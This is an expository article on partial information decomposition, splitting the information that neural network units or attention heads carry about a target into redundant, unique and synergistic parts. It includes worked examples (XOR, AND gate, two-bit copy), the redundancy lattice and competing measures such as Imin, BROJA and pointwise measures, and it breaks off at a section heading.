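# Partial information decomposition of redundant and synergistic information in neural networks

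## Information carried jointly by several units

Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that several variables together carry about another variable into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Redundant information is available from each variable on its own, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the variables together. Williams and Beer (2010) proposed the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* as an extension of Claude Shannon's information theory. One use they had in mind was in neuroscience, to study the information that the responses of different neurons carry about a stimulus. Researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks.

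A neural network spreads its work over many units, which may be neurons or larger components such as the attention heads of a language model. It is easiest to measure how much information each unit carries on its own, but these amounts generally don't add up to the information the group carries. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with letters. A message is sent redundantly if two letters each contain all of it, and synergistically if one letter contains the encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, since neither is any use alone. Classical information theory has no quantity that separates these two effects.

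### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a variable. If $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once the observer knows $X$. Mutual information is the reduction:

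$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X).$$

Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Conditional mutual information, $I(X_2;Y|X_1) = H(Y|X_1) - H(Y|X_1,X_2)$, is the information $X_2$ adds about $Y$ when $X_1$ is already known. By the chain rule, the joint information $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ is the information $X_1$ alone carries about $Y$ plus what $X_2$ then adds.

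Suppose a network sorts equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, so the label has 1 bit of entropy. One neuron is either on or off, and its state matches the label on 90% of the pictures of each kind. Seeing its state leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the neuron carries 0.531 bits. A second neuron is equally reliable, so it also carries 0.531 bits alone, and its errors are independent of the first neuron's. The two neurons agree on 82% of the pictures, where the label is nearly certain, and disagree on 18%, where cat and dog are equally likely. Together they carry 0.742 bits, so the second neuron adds only 0.211 bits to the first, about 40% of what it carries alone.

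### Three systems of two bits

The three cleaner cases below show how much the joint information can differ from the sum of the information each source carries alone. In each case, the target $Y$ is one fair bit and the two sources together determine it completely, so the joint information is 1 bit.

- **Two copies.** Both $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal $Y$. Each carries 1 bit alone, so the single values sum to 2, and that sum counts the same bit twice.
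- **Exclusive-or (XOR).** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits, and $Y$ is 1 when they differ. Whatever $X_1$ is, $Y$ is still a coin toss. Each source alone carries nothing, and the pair carries everything.
- **One informative source.** $X_1$ equals $Y$ and $X_2$ is an unrelated coin. The single values are 1 and 0, and here the sum does give the right answer.

Anyone who ranked units by their individual mutual information with the target would discard both inputs of the XOR and count the information in the two copies twice.

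### Four atoms and three equations

Williams and Beer name the parts, which the literature calls atoms. For two sources there are four: redundant information, information unique to $X_1$, information unique to $X_2$, and synergistic information. (With more sources the parts themselves combine, and keeping track of them takes an ordered structure, a lattice.) Write the four as Red, Unq₁, Unq₂ and Syn. Each source alone carries whatever is redundant plus whatever is unique to it, and the pair carries all four:

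$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Subtracting the first line from the third gives $I(X_2;Y|X_1) = \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (Chicharro and Panzeri, 2016) describes conditioning on one source as removing the redundant component and adding the synergistic one. Conditional mutual information therefore does not measure unique information alone.

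The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which anyone can compute from the joint probabilities. The right-hand sides are the problem. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the system as "three equations and four unknowns". A value for any one atom settles the other three. If someone supplies Red, then

$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + \text{Red},$$

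and the unique parts follow by subtraction. But Shannon's theory doesn't supply Red, and a fourth equation has to come from a definition of what redundancy is.

The equations still limit the answer if no atom can be negative. Most people want this condition, though some later definitions give it up. Under it, Red cannot exceed the smaller of the two single informations, and it must be large enough to keep Syn from dropping below zero. In the three systems above, these limits allow only one answer. The two copies have 1 bit of redundancy, the XOR has 1 bit of synergy, and the informative source has 1 bit of unique information. This is why the textbook examples look uncontroversial. For the cat and dog neurons, however, redundancy can lie anywhere from 0.320 to 0.531 bits. The 0.211 bits that the second neuron adds are all unique to it at the low end and all synergy at the high end.

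### The AND gate

The standard example of this freedom is the AND gate. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits, and $Y$ is 1 only when both are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The entropy of $Y$ is 0.811 bits, and since the two inputs determine $Y$, $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ is also 0.811 bits. When $X_1$ is 0, $Y$ is certainly 0, and when $X_1$ is 1, $Y$ equals $X_2$, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Each case occurs half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. $X_1$ therefore carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about $Y$, and by symmetry so does $X_2$.

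The joint information exceeds the sum of the information each unit carries alone by 0.189 bits, so the equations imply that synergy is 0.189 bits larger than redundancy. They don't determine either quantity separately. Redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits, with synergy correspondingly between 0.189 and 0.5 bits.

Published values for the redundancy fall at both ends of that range. Griffith and Koch (2011), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, argue that two sources can carry redundant information about a target only if they carry information about each other. The gate's inputs are independent, so on this view the redundancy is zero, each input has 0.311 bits of unique information, and 0.189 bits are synergistic. Williams and Beer's own redundancy measure gives the maximum, because it compares how much information each source provides about each outcome of the target,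 and the two inputs provide equal amounts. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, calculate that under this measure 0.311 bits are redundant, none are unique, and 0.5 bits are synergistic.

The disagreement is over whether a function can create redundancy that its inputs did not have. Arguably it can. When both inputs to an AND gate are 0, an observer of either input learns the same fact, that the output is 0, even if the inputs are independent. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) separates redundancy that comes from correlation between the sources from redundancy that doesn't. For the AND gate with independent inputs, it finds about 0.311 bits of redundancy, none of it from correlation. Griffith and Koch's premise excludes redundancy of this kind, so their value of zero follows from the premise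 and is not a finding about the gate. The higher figure likewise follows from its premise, which relies on comparing amounts of information. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 competing approaches to the question.

### What interaction information hides

Long before PID there was a single number for three variables. William McGill introduced interaction information in 1954. With the sign used throughout this text, it is

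$$I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y).$$

Substituting the atoms into this formula cancels the unique parts and leaves Red − Syn, which is positive when redundancy exceeds synergy and negative when synergy exceeds redundancy. Chicharro and Panzeri's co-information uses the same sign, but Williams and Beer, like Timme and colleagues, use the opposite one. With the sign used here, the cat and dog neurons score +0.320 and the AND gate scores −0.189.

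Interaction information is attractive because it can be computed without defining redundancy. According to Timme and colleagues, many authors used it directly as a measure of synergy, which treats redundancy and synergy as mutually exclusive. But a system can contain both, as Griffith and Koch's RdnXor circuit does, with one bit of each. Each source consists of a letter and a digit. The letter is the same in both sources, and the target copies it. The digits are independent, and the target contains their XOR. Every state of the target therefore carries one redundant bit, from the letter, and one synergistic bit, from the digits. These cancel, so the interaction information is zero.

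| System | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ | $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ | Interaction information | Possible redundancy | Possible synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| One informative source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | −0.189 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| RdnXor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| A different bit in each source | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

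In the last row, the target is the pair of two independent bits, and each source holds one of them. All its mutual informations match those of RdnXor. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, criticize interaction information more generally because it cannot distinguish independent variables from a system whose redundancy and synergy cancel. In the table, even all three mutual informations together cannot distinguish this system from RdnXor. Telling them apart requires more detail from the joint probabilities.

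### Sources and targets in a neural network

To apply partial information decomposition to a network, a researcher has to choose the source variables and the target variable. The sources are usually the activations of single neurons, whole attention heads, or the experts in a mixture-of-experts model (a network that routes each token to a few of many parallel modules). They can also be inputs, such as an image and its caption. A trained network is normally deterministic, so the probabilities come from the inputs fed through it, and a different dataset can give a different decomposition for the same units.

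The choice of target determines what the decomposition describes. With the true label as the target, it describes what an observer could learn about the world from the activations, while with the model's own output it describes the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. For example, if two heads respond to the same misleading cue and the model follows it, the heads may be perfectly redundant about the output but carry almost no information about the label. The target can also be a future state. Riedl and Rosas describe a test that takes the present states of two units as the sources and their joint state some steps later as the target, so the decomposition describes how the system evolves.

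Williams and Beer point out that, unlike mutual information, the atoms change when target and source are swapped. In the AND gate with $X_1$ as the target and $X_2$ and $Y$ as the sources, $X_2$ alone carries no information about $X_1$, so redundancy must be zero. $Y$ alone carries 0.311 bits and the two together carry 0.5, which leaves 0.189 bits of synergy. The gate and its probabilities are the same as before, but the decomposition is now fully determined, while the one with $Y$ as the target is open to dispute. Interaction information stays at −0.189 because it treats all three variables alike.

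### Ablation and activation patching

The methods so far use activations as they occur, but the other common way to study a unit is to change its activation and measure the effect on the output. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the average and the resampled value delete only the information that varies across inputs, while zero can push the network far from its usual range of activations. Activation patching is more targeted. In the recipe from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), an experimenter runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation substituted and measures how the scores for "Paris"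 and "Rome" change. Patching from a clean prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching in the reverse direction tests whether the behaviour needs the component, and the two tests can give different results.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out which claims each kind of evidence supports. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still not cause the refusal, because something earlier in the network may cause both. Mutual information, and every atom computed from it, is evidence of association only. Overwriting the layer and measuring the refusal rate gives evidence of causation, but only for the prompts and replacement values tested.

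## Decomposing information from more than two sources

Three sources can be grouped in seven ways: three single sources, three pairs, and all three together. The mutual information between each group and the target gives one equation, but there are 18 atoms, so the system is 11 equations short, compared with one for two sources. Many of the new atoms mix redundancy with synergy. For example, some information might be available from $X_3$ alone and also from $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, but not from $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. It is redundant because there are two ways to get it, and synergistic because one of those ways requires two sources. Williams and Beer designed their scheme to keep track of such mixtures for any number of sources.

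### The redundancy lattice

The scheme allows redundancy between groups of sources as well as between single ones. A collection is a list of such groups, so {3}{12} contains two groups, $X_3$ alone and $X_1, X_2$ together. Its redundancy, written $I_\cap(\{3\}\{12\})$, is the information about the target that is available both from $X_3$ and from the pair $X_1, X_2$.

Many collections are equivalent to simpler ones. $X_1$ and $X_2$ together provide everything that $X_1$ provides, so the redundancy between {1} and {12} is everything $X_1$ provides. Williams and Beer therefore drop any group that contains another group in the same collection. The remaining collections, in which no group contains another, are called antichains. Two sources have four antichains, {1}{2}, {1}, {2} and {12}, and three sources have 18.

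Collection $\alpha$ lies below collection $\beta$ if every group in $\beta$ contains some group in $\alpha$ (a group counts as containing itself). Information that all the groups in $\alpha$ provide is then available from every group in $\beta$. For three sources, {1}{2}{3} is at the bottom and {123} is at the top. The collection {3}{12} lies below both {3} and {12}, and above {1}{3} and {2}{3}. The order is partial because neither {3} nor {12} lies below the other. The collections form the redundancy lattice under this order.

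A redundancy measure assigns a number of bits to each point of the lattice. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, list the three axioms that Williams and Beer wanted it to satisfy:

- **Symmetry.** The order in which a collection lists its groups makes no difference.
- **Self-redundancy.** The redundancy of a single group is its ordinary mutual information with the target.
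- **Monotonicity.** Adding a group to a collection never increases the redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new group contains one that is already there.

The second half of monotonicity justifies dropping the larger groups. Self-redundancy fixes seven of the 18 values for three sources, and a definition of redundancy has to supply the other 11. Liardi and colleagues report that some later measures violate the first half of monotonicity, but almost all satisfy the rest.

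### From redundancies to atoms

Redundancy values are cumulative. The value at a point includes everything available at the points below it, so if $\Pi(\beta)$ is the atom at point $\beta$,

$$I_\cap(\alpha) = \sum_{\beta \preceq \alpha} \Pi(\beta).$$

To recover the atoms, start at the bottom, where the atom equals the redundancy, and work upwards. At each point, subtract all the atoms lower down:

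$$\Pi(\alpha) = I_\cap(\alpha) - \sum_{\beta \prec \alpha} \Pi(\beta).$$

This procedure is called Möbius inversion. For two sources it recovers the four atoms, with redundancy at {1}{2}, unique information at {1} and {2}, and synergy at {12}.

Möbius inversion gives exactly one set of atoms for any redundancy measure, but some of the atoms can be negative. Williams and Beer proved that their measure never produces a negative atom, but Rauh and colleagues stress that this isn't true of every measure.

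### What the 18 atoms mean

The 18 atoms for three sources fall into eight kinds. The last column of the table shows how many of the seven groups of sources are each enough to obtain the information.

| Atoms | Number | What an observer needs | Groups that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | any one source | 7 |
| {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} | 3 | either of two particular sources | 6 |
| {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12} | 3 | one particular source, or the other two together | 5 |
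| {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 | one particular source | 4 |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | any two sources | 4 |
| {12}{13}, {12}{23}, {13}{23} | 3 | one particular source plus either of the others | 3 |
| {12}, {13}, {23} | 3 | one particular pair | 2 |
| {123} | 1 | all three sources | 1 |

Cryptographers build systems in which all the information about a secret is in the atom {12}{13}{23}. For example, let a secret $s$ and an independent random number $r$ each be equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and let the three sources be the remainders of $r$, $r+s$ and $r+2s$ after division by 3. No single source reveals anything about $s$, but any two determine it, so all 1.585 bits of the secret are in {12}{13}{23}.

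Adding a source also splits the existing atoms. When $X_3$ joins an analysis of $X_1$ and $X_2$, their redundancy divides into {1}{2}{3}, which $X_3$ also provides, and {1}{2}, which it doesn't. The information unique to $X_1$ in the two-source analysis divides into {1}, {1}{3} and {1}{23}, and the synergy divides into five atoms. An attention head can therefore seem to carry unique information only because the researcher left another head out of the analysis.

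### A worked example: parity with a copy

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, let $Y$ be their XOR, and let $X_3$ be a copy of $Y$. Neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ alone gives any information about $Y$, but $X_3$ gives the whole bit, as do every pair of sources and all three together.

The axioms, together with the condition that no atom is negative, are enough to fill in the entire lattice:

1. Eight of the 18 collections include {1} or {2} as a group. By monotonicity, their redundancy can't exceed what that single source carries, so it is zero.
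2. For {3}{12}, treat the pair $X_1, X_2$ as one source. It determines $Y$ and so does $X_3$, which is the case of two copies again, and the redundancy must be 1 bit.
3. The other nine collections all lie above {3}{12}, so their redundancy is at least 1 bit. Since $Y$ has only 1 bit, it is exactly 1.

Subtracting from the bottom up gives the atoms. They are zero at the eight points where the redundancy is zero. At {3}{12} the redundancy is 1 bit and all the atoms below it are zero, so the atom is 1 bit. At {3} the redundancy is also 1 bit, but the atom at {3}{12} already accounts for it, so the atom at {3} is zero. The atoms at the remaining eight points are zero for the same reason, so the bit contributes to ten redundancy values but only one atom.

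This bit looks synergistic in an analysis of only $X_1$ and $X_2$, and unique to $X_3$ in an analysis of only $X_1$ and $X_3$. Neither description holds when the analysis includes all three sources.

Interaction information is less useful with three sources than with two. The three-source version adds the information from each single source, subtracts the information from each pair and adds the information from all three together. For parity with a copy, this gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. Williams and Beer compare a target that is the XOR of three independent bits, which is pure synergy, with a target that all three sources copy, which is pure redundancy. Interaction information is +1 in both cases. The formula adds both {123} and {1}{2}{3}, so its sign doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

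### How fast the atoms multiply

The number of atoms is 4 for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five, 7,828,352 for six and more than $5 \times 10^{22}$ for eight. Each count is two less than the corresponding term of the Dedekind numbers, a sequence from combinatorics.

This rules out a full decomposition of a network at the level of its units. The smallest GPT-2 language model has 12 attention heads in each layer, so nobody could list the atoms for one layer. Williams and Beer suggest working down the lattice, because under monotonicity a redundancy of zero at one point implies zero at every point below it. In the parity example, the zeros at {1} and {2} imply zeros at six other collections. But this saves much computation only if many redundancies are zero, and I see no reason to expect that for attention heads, whose functions often overlap.

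### Building the atoms from parts and wholes

Williams and Beer start with redundancy and derive the atoms by subtraction. Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020), in *Bits and Pieces*, define the atoms first instead. Each atom is defined by a row of yes-or-no entries, one for each group of sources, showing whether the atom is part of the information that group carries. The atom in the parity example has "no" for {1} and {2} and "yes" for the other five groups.

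Three rules limit the possible rows. The empty group carries no information, the full set carries all of it, and a group carries whatever any smaller group inside it carries. For three sources, exactly 18 rows follow these rules, and they match the 18 points of the lattice. The redundancy of a collection is the sum of all atoms whose rows have a "yes" for every group in that collection.

In this construction, symmetry, self-redundancy and the second half of monotonicity follow from the definitions. The first half of monotonicity doesn't, and Gutknecht and colleagues reject it because one piece of information can be part of another and still amount to more bits. An observation that makes the true outcome look less likely provides a negative amount of information about that outcome, so a larger piece that consists of a smaller one plus something misleading can have a lower total. This is a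 reason to tolerate negative atoms, but it doesn't make them easier to interpret.

Each atom also corresponds to a logical statement. The atom {3}{12} is the information an observer can get if and only if they have $X_3$, or both $X_1$ and $X_2$. The redundancy at the same point is everything they can get whichever of these they have, including information that $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone would give them.

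### Starting from synergy

Redundancy is not the only possible starting point. Any other quantity will do if it supplies enough independent equations to determine the atoms, and Gutknecht and colleagues check several candidates:

- Weak synergy is the information that none of the listed groups provides, and it works. So does union information, the information that at least one of the groups provides, since it is the joint information minus the weak synergy.
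- Moderate synergy adds the requirement that the groups provide the information once an observer pools them. It works too, with the ordinary mutual informations filling in some of the equations.
- Strong synergy also requires that no smaller pool of the groups is enough. This is perhaps the most natural meaning of the word, but it fails. For three sources, the strong synergy of {1}{2}{3} and that of {12}{13}{23} are both equal to the atom {123}, so two of the equations are the same.
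- Unique information works only trivially, because a definition that covers every collection amounts to defining each atom separately.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, start from synergy, using an idea from data privacy. For a given collection of groups of sources, they look for a signal computed from all the sources that is independent of each group. They define synergy as the most information such a signal can carry about the target. For the AND gate, the best signal that reveals nothing about either input is the XOR of the inputs, which carries 0.311 bits about the output. Möbius inversion on a related lattice then yields one atom for each collection.

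These atoms, however, differ from those of an ordinary PID. For the AND gate, the remaining 0.5 bits go to the atom that corresponds to redundancy, and the unique atoms are zero. In a PID, each input's redundant and unique parts would have to add up to the 0.311 bits that the input carries. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that, in general, this decomposition breaks the equations linking atoms to the information each source carries alone. It is a sound answer to the privacy question, but its numbers aren't comparable to those of a standard PID because they measure different things.

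### The backbone

The same 2020 paper offers a much shorter decomposition. Let $B^m$ be the most information that a signal can carry about the target while revealing nothing about any group of $m$ sources. When $m = 0$ there is no constraint, so $B^0$ is the whole joint information. When $m$ equals the number of sources, $n$, the signal can reveal nothing, so $B^n$ is zero. $B^m$ never increases with $m$, so the $n$ differences $B^{m-1} - B^m$, called backbone atoms, are never negative, and they add up to the joint information. Rosas and colleagues simulated systems of spins (variables with two states) in which the sources and target interacted only in groups of a fixed size. For each size, they found almost all the information in a single backbone atom.

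The idea also applies to an ordinary PID. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) describes the $k$-th component as the information that requires access to exactly $k$ sources. For three sources, the 18 atoms are sorted by the size of the smallest group of sources that suffices to obtain them. Ten atoms are in the first component, seven in the second and one in the third.

This grouping discards most of the detail PID gives about redundancy. The first component contains the bit in the parity example, because $X_3$ alone provides it, along with any bit that all three sources copy and any bit that only $X_3$ holds. The backbone shows how many units an observer must read at once, but not how many different sets of units would suffice.

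It also takes more computation than it appears to. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, note that the number of quantities to evaluate grows linearly only if the calculation starts from synergy; starting from redundancy still requires the full set of atoms. Riedl and Rosas point out that even with synergy, each term requires an optimisation over the joint states of all the sources, and 100 on-off neurons have about $10^{30}$ joint states. They recommend the exact method only for a small number of sources, for example after sorting a model's attention heads into a few functional modules. For larger numbers of sources, researchers use summary measures that don't compute the individual atoms.

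## Competing definitions of redundancy

The whole decomposition depends on the choice of redundancy measure. Williams and Beer proposed one in 2010, and critics soon found a small system for which its result looked wrong. They proposed a property that would rule out that result and a new measure that satisfied it. Others then objected to the property, or found a different system for which the new measure's result looked wrong. This has happened often enough that Liardi and colleagues could compare 19 measures.

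### The minimum over outcomes

Williams and Beer start from the fact that mutual information is an average over the outcomes of the target. Two sources can have the same average and still be informative about different outcomes. They therefore work with specific information, the average reduction in surprise that a source $X$ gives about one outcome $y$:

$$I(Y{=}y;X) = \sum_x p(x|y)\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p(y|x)}\right].$$

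Their measure, $I_{\min}$, takes the smallest specific information that any source provides about each outcome, then averages over outcomes:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i).$$

Suppose the target $Y$ is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, that $X_1$ is 1 only when $Y$ is 2, and that $X_2$ is 1 only when $Y$ is 1. Each source carries 0.918 bits about $Y$, so defining redundancy as the smaller of the two mutual informations would make all of it redundant. $I_{\min}$ gives 0.585 bits, because either source always narrows the three possible values of $Y$ to at most two. Each source then has a third of a bit of unique information, which reflects the one outcome it can identify with certainty.

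### The two-bit copy

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits and let the target be the pair of them. Each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. Knowing $X_1$ raises the probability of the true outcome to 1/2, which is 1 bit of specific information, and knowing $X_2$ does the same. The minimum is 1 bit for every outcome, so $I_{\min}$ is 1 bit. By the equations for two sources, the synergy is then 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit and the unique parts are zero, although each source provides a bit about the target that the other does not provide.

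Harder and colleagues said the problem arises because $I_{\min}$ compares only the amount of information each source gives, not its content. $X_1$ gives information about the first component of the target, and $X_2$ gives the same amount about the second.

They also showed that the error can distort an analysis of a system that changes over time. In their example, one unit never changes its state and a second unit copies the latest state of an outside unit. They decomposed the information that the outside unit transfers to the pair. $I_{\min}$ classifies all of it as synergy, which would mean that its effect depended on the pair's present state, but the second unit copies the outside unit whatever that state is. Their measure classifies all of it as unique to the outside unit, and $I_{\min}$ does the same if the target excludes the unchanging unit. In randomly generated systems, the gap between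 the two measures grew with the number of values the target could take, which matters for neural networks because their outputs often have many possible values.

### The identity property

Harder and colleagues proposed a fourth requirement to go with the three axioms of Williams and Beer. If the target is a copy of the two sources, their redundancy must equal the mutual information between them:

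$$I_\cap(X_1,X_2;(X_1,X_2)) = I(X_1;X_2).$$

Under the identity property, redundancy must be 1 bit when the two bits are identical and must fall to zero as they become independent. By contrast, $I_{\min}$ stays at 1 bit throughout.

Their own measure, $I_{\text{red}}$, counts only the part of one source's information that the other source could also express. Each value of a source gives a probability distribution over the target's outcomes. For each distribution from $X_1$, the measure finds the closest mixture of $X_2$'s distributions. In the two-bit copy, with the outcomes in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, observing $X_1 = 0$ gives (½, ½, 0, 0). The distributions for $X_2$ are (½, 0, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 0, ½), and every mixture of them leaves the first bit a fair coin. The closest mixture is the uniform distribution, which is the target's distribution before anything is observed, so $X_2$ can express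 none of the information that $X_1$ provides. The same calculation in the other direction also gives zero, and the measure takes the smaller of the two results. It works only for two sources.

Ince later proposed a weaker form, the independent identity property. It requires zero redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent sources, but does not constrain redundancy when the sources are correlated. Liardi and colleagues report that many researchers have adopted it.

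Finn and Lizier reject both identity properties because they think independent sources can share information about the target. If the four outcomes are renamed A, B, C and D, in the same order as before, observing $X_1 = 0$ rules out C and D, and observing $X_2 = 0$ rules out B and D. Both observations rule out D, so the sources arguably share information. Chicharro answers that the target's composition matters, so redundancy should be allowed to change when the outcomes are renamed. A worked example can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what information is.

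### Decision problems and the BROJA measure

Another way to define "the same information" precisely is by what an observer can do with it. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) considers an agent who chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and the value of the target. $X_1$ has unique information if, for some set of actions and rewards, an agent who sees only $X_1$ can expect a higher reward than one who sees only $X_2$. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this using a player, Alice, who must be able to prove that her variable contains information the other lacks.

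Whether such a decision problem exists depends on how $X_1$ relates to the target and how $X_2$ relates to the target. It doesn't depend on how the sources relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues assume that the amount of unique information also depends on those two relationships alone. They then consider every joint distribution $Q$ that agrees with the real one, $P$, about the pair $(X_1, Y)$ and the pair $(X_2, Y)$, call this set $\Delta_P$, and define

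$$\text{Unq}_1 = \min_{Q\in\Delta_P} I_Q(X_1;Y|X_2).$$

Conditional information is unique information plus synergy. Under the assumption, the unique part is the same for every $Q$ in the set, so minimizing conditional information over the set removes as much synergy as possible. Researchers call the measure BROJA, after its authors' initials. A second condition distinguishes it from other measures that satisfy the assumption: the two pair distributions alone must not be enough to determine whether there is synergy.

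The AND gate and the two-bit copy show how the minimisation works:

- **AND gate.** Each input, taken with the output, has the same statistics as the other. One allowed $Q$ makes the two inputs identical: both 0 half the time, both 1 with output 0 a quarter of the time, and both 1 with output 1 the remaining quarter. Under this $Q$ the second input adds nothing to the first, so the unique information is zero, the redundancy is 0.311 bits and the synergy is 0.5 bits.
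- **Two-bit copy.** The target already contains both sources, so the pair distributions fix everything and $Q$ can only be the real distribution. Each source has 1 bit of unique information and the redundancy is zero, as the identity property requires.

According to *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, Griffith and Koch's 2014 formulation is equivalent to BROJA. It therefore gives the AND gate 0.311 bits of redundancy, whereas their earlier premise that independent sources have no redundant information implies zero.

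The AND gate also illustrates the main objection to BROJA. The gate's real inputs are independent, but the minimising distribution makes them perfect copies of each other. Liardi and colleagues cite several authors who argue that BROJA overestimates redundancy by inflating the correlation between sources in this way. But Bertschinger and colleagues proved that BROJA gives the smallest redundancy of any non-negative, continuous measure that satisfies their assumption. A non-negative measure that gives a lower redundancy must therefore violate the assumption or continuity. Ince rejected the assumption, arguing that a single agent with a reward is too narrow a setting, and found violations of it in a wider class of games.

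The cat and dog neurons, which are each right 90% of the time, illustrate the assumption. BROJA assigns them 0.531 bits of redundancy, which is all the information either one carries. It would assign the same amount if the second neuron were an exact copy of the first. Only the synergy would differ, at 0.211 bits for neurons with independent errors and zero for copies. Redundancy in this sense means that the two neurons are equally useful for any task when used alone, but it does not show whether they respond the same way to each input.

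BROJA is also limited to two sources. Rauh and colleagues proved that it cannot be extended to the full lattice while keeping every atom non-negative.

### Pointwise measures

A pointwise measure computes redundancy separately for each combination of source and target values, then averages the results. Some of the separate values are negative. For example, when the inputs to an AND gate are 0 and 1, the output is 0, but seeing only the second input lowers the probability of 0 from 75% to 50%, so that input provides −0.585 bits. For each of the four equally likely input pairs, the table lists the information from each input, the information from both, and the redundancy under three measures. The redundancies follow from the formulas that Liardi and colleagues collect.

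| Inputs and output | $X_1$ alone | $X_2$ alone | Both | Common change in surprisal | Finn and Lizier | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 → 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 0, 1 → 0 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 | −0.170 |
| 1, 0 → 0 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 | −0.170 |
| 1, 1 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.104 | 0.561 | 0.123 |

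Ince's measure, common change in surprisal, adds the two single values and subtracts the joint one, which gives a local version of interaction information. It counts the result only when both single values, the joint value and the result itself have the same sign, so that the sources push an observer's belief in the same direction. In the second and third rows the inputs push in opposite directions and nothing counts. In the last row they agree, but 1 + 1 − 2 leaves no overlap. (In general Ince evaluates this on the most random distribution that preserves the sources' joint distribution and each source's relation to the target. For the AND gate that is the real distribution.)

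Finn and Lizier split the information from each observation into two terms. The informative term, $\log_2 1/p(x)$, is how surprising the observation was. The misinformative term, $\log_2 1/p(x|y)$, is how surprising it would still be to someone who knew the outcome. They take the minimum of each term over the sources and define redundancy as the informative minimum minus the misinformative one. In the second row, both inputs have an informative term of 1 bit, and their misinformative terms are 0.585 and 1.585 bits, so the redundancy is 1 − 0.585 = 0.415 bits.

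Makkeh and colleagues built their measure on shared exclusions, the possibilities that all the sources rule out. They imagine an observer who learns only that $X_1$ has its actual value or $X_2$ has its actual value, without learning which. In the second row, this statement is "$X_1$ is 0 or $X_2$ is 1". It leaves three of the four input combinations, two of which give an output of 0, so the probability of the true output falls from 3/4 to 2/3 and the redundancy is −0.170 bits. In the two-bit copy, the corresponding statement rules out one of the four outcomes, D, and raises the probability of the true outcome from 1/4 to 1/3, so the redundancy is 0.415 bits.

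The three measures also give different values for the copy. Common change in surprisal gives zero, since the local values are 1, 1 and 2 bits for every outcome. Finn and Lizier's measure gives 1 bit, as $I_{\min}$ does, because it also compares amounts of information.

Pointwise measures work for any number of sources. They are usually criticized because their atoms can be negative and because redundancy can exceed the information a single source carries, which violates the inequality in the monotonicity axiom. Under Finn and Lizier's measure, each input to the AND gate has −0.25 bits of unique information. Finn and Lizier, like Makkeh and colleagues, interpret such values as misinformation. This interpretation is coherent, but negative values make it hard to use the atoms as a budget of what each unit contributes. Ince's measure is also discontinuous, so a small change in the probabilities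 can make it jump. Liardi and colleagues warn that such jumps are troublesome with noisy, high-dimensional data and few samples.

### Variables that both sources can produce

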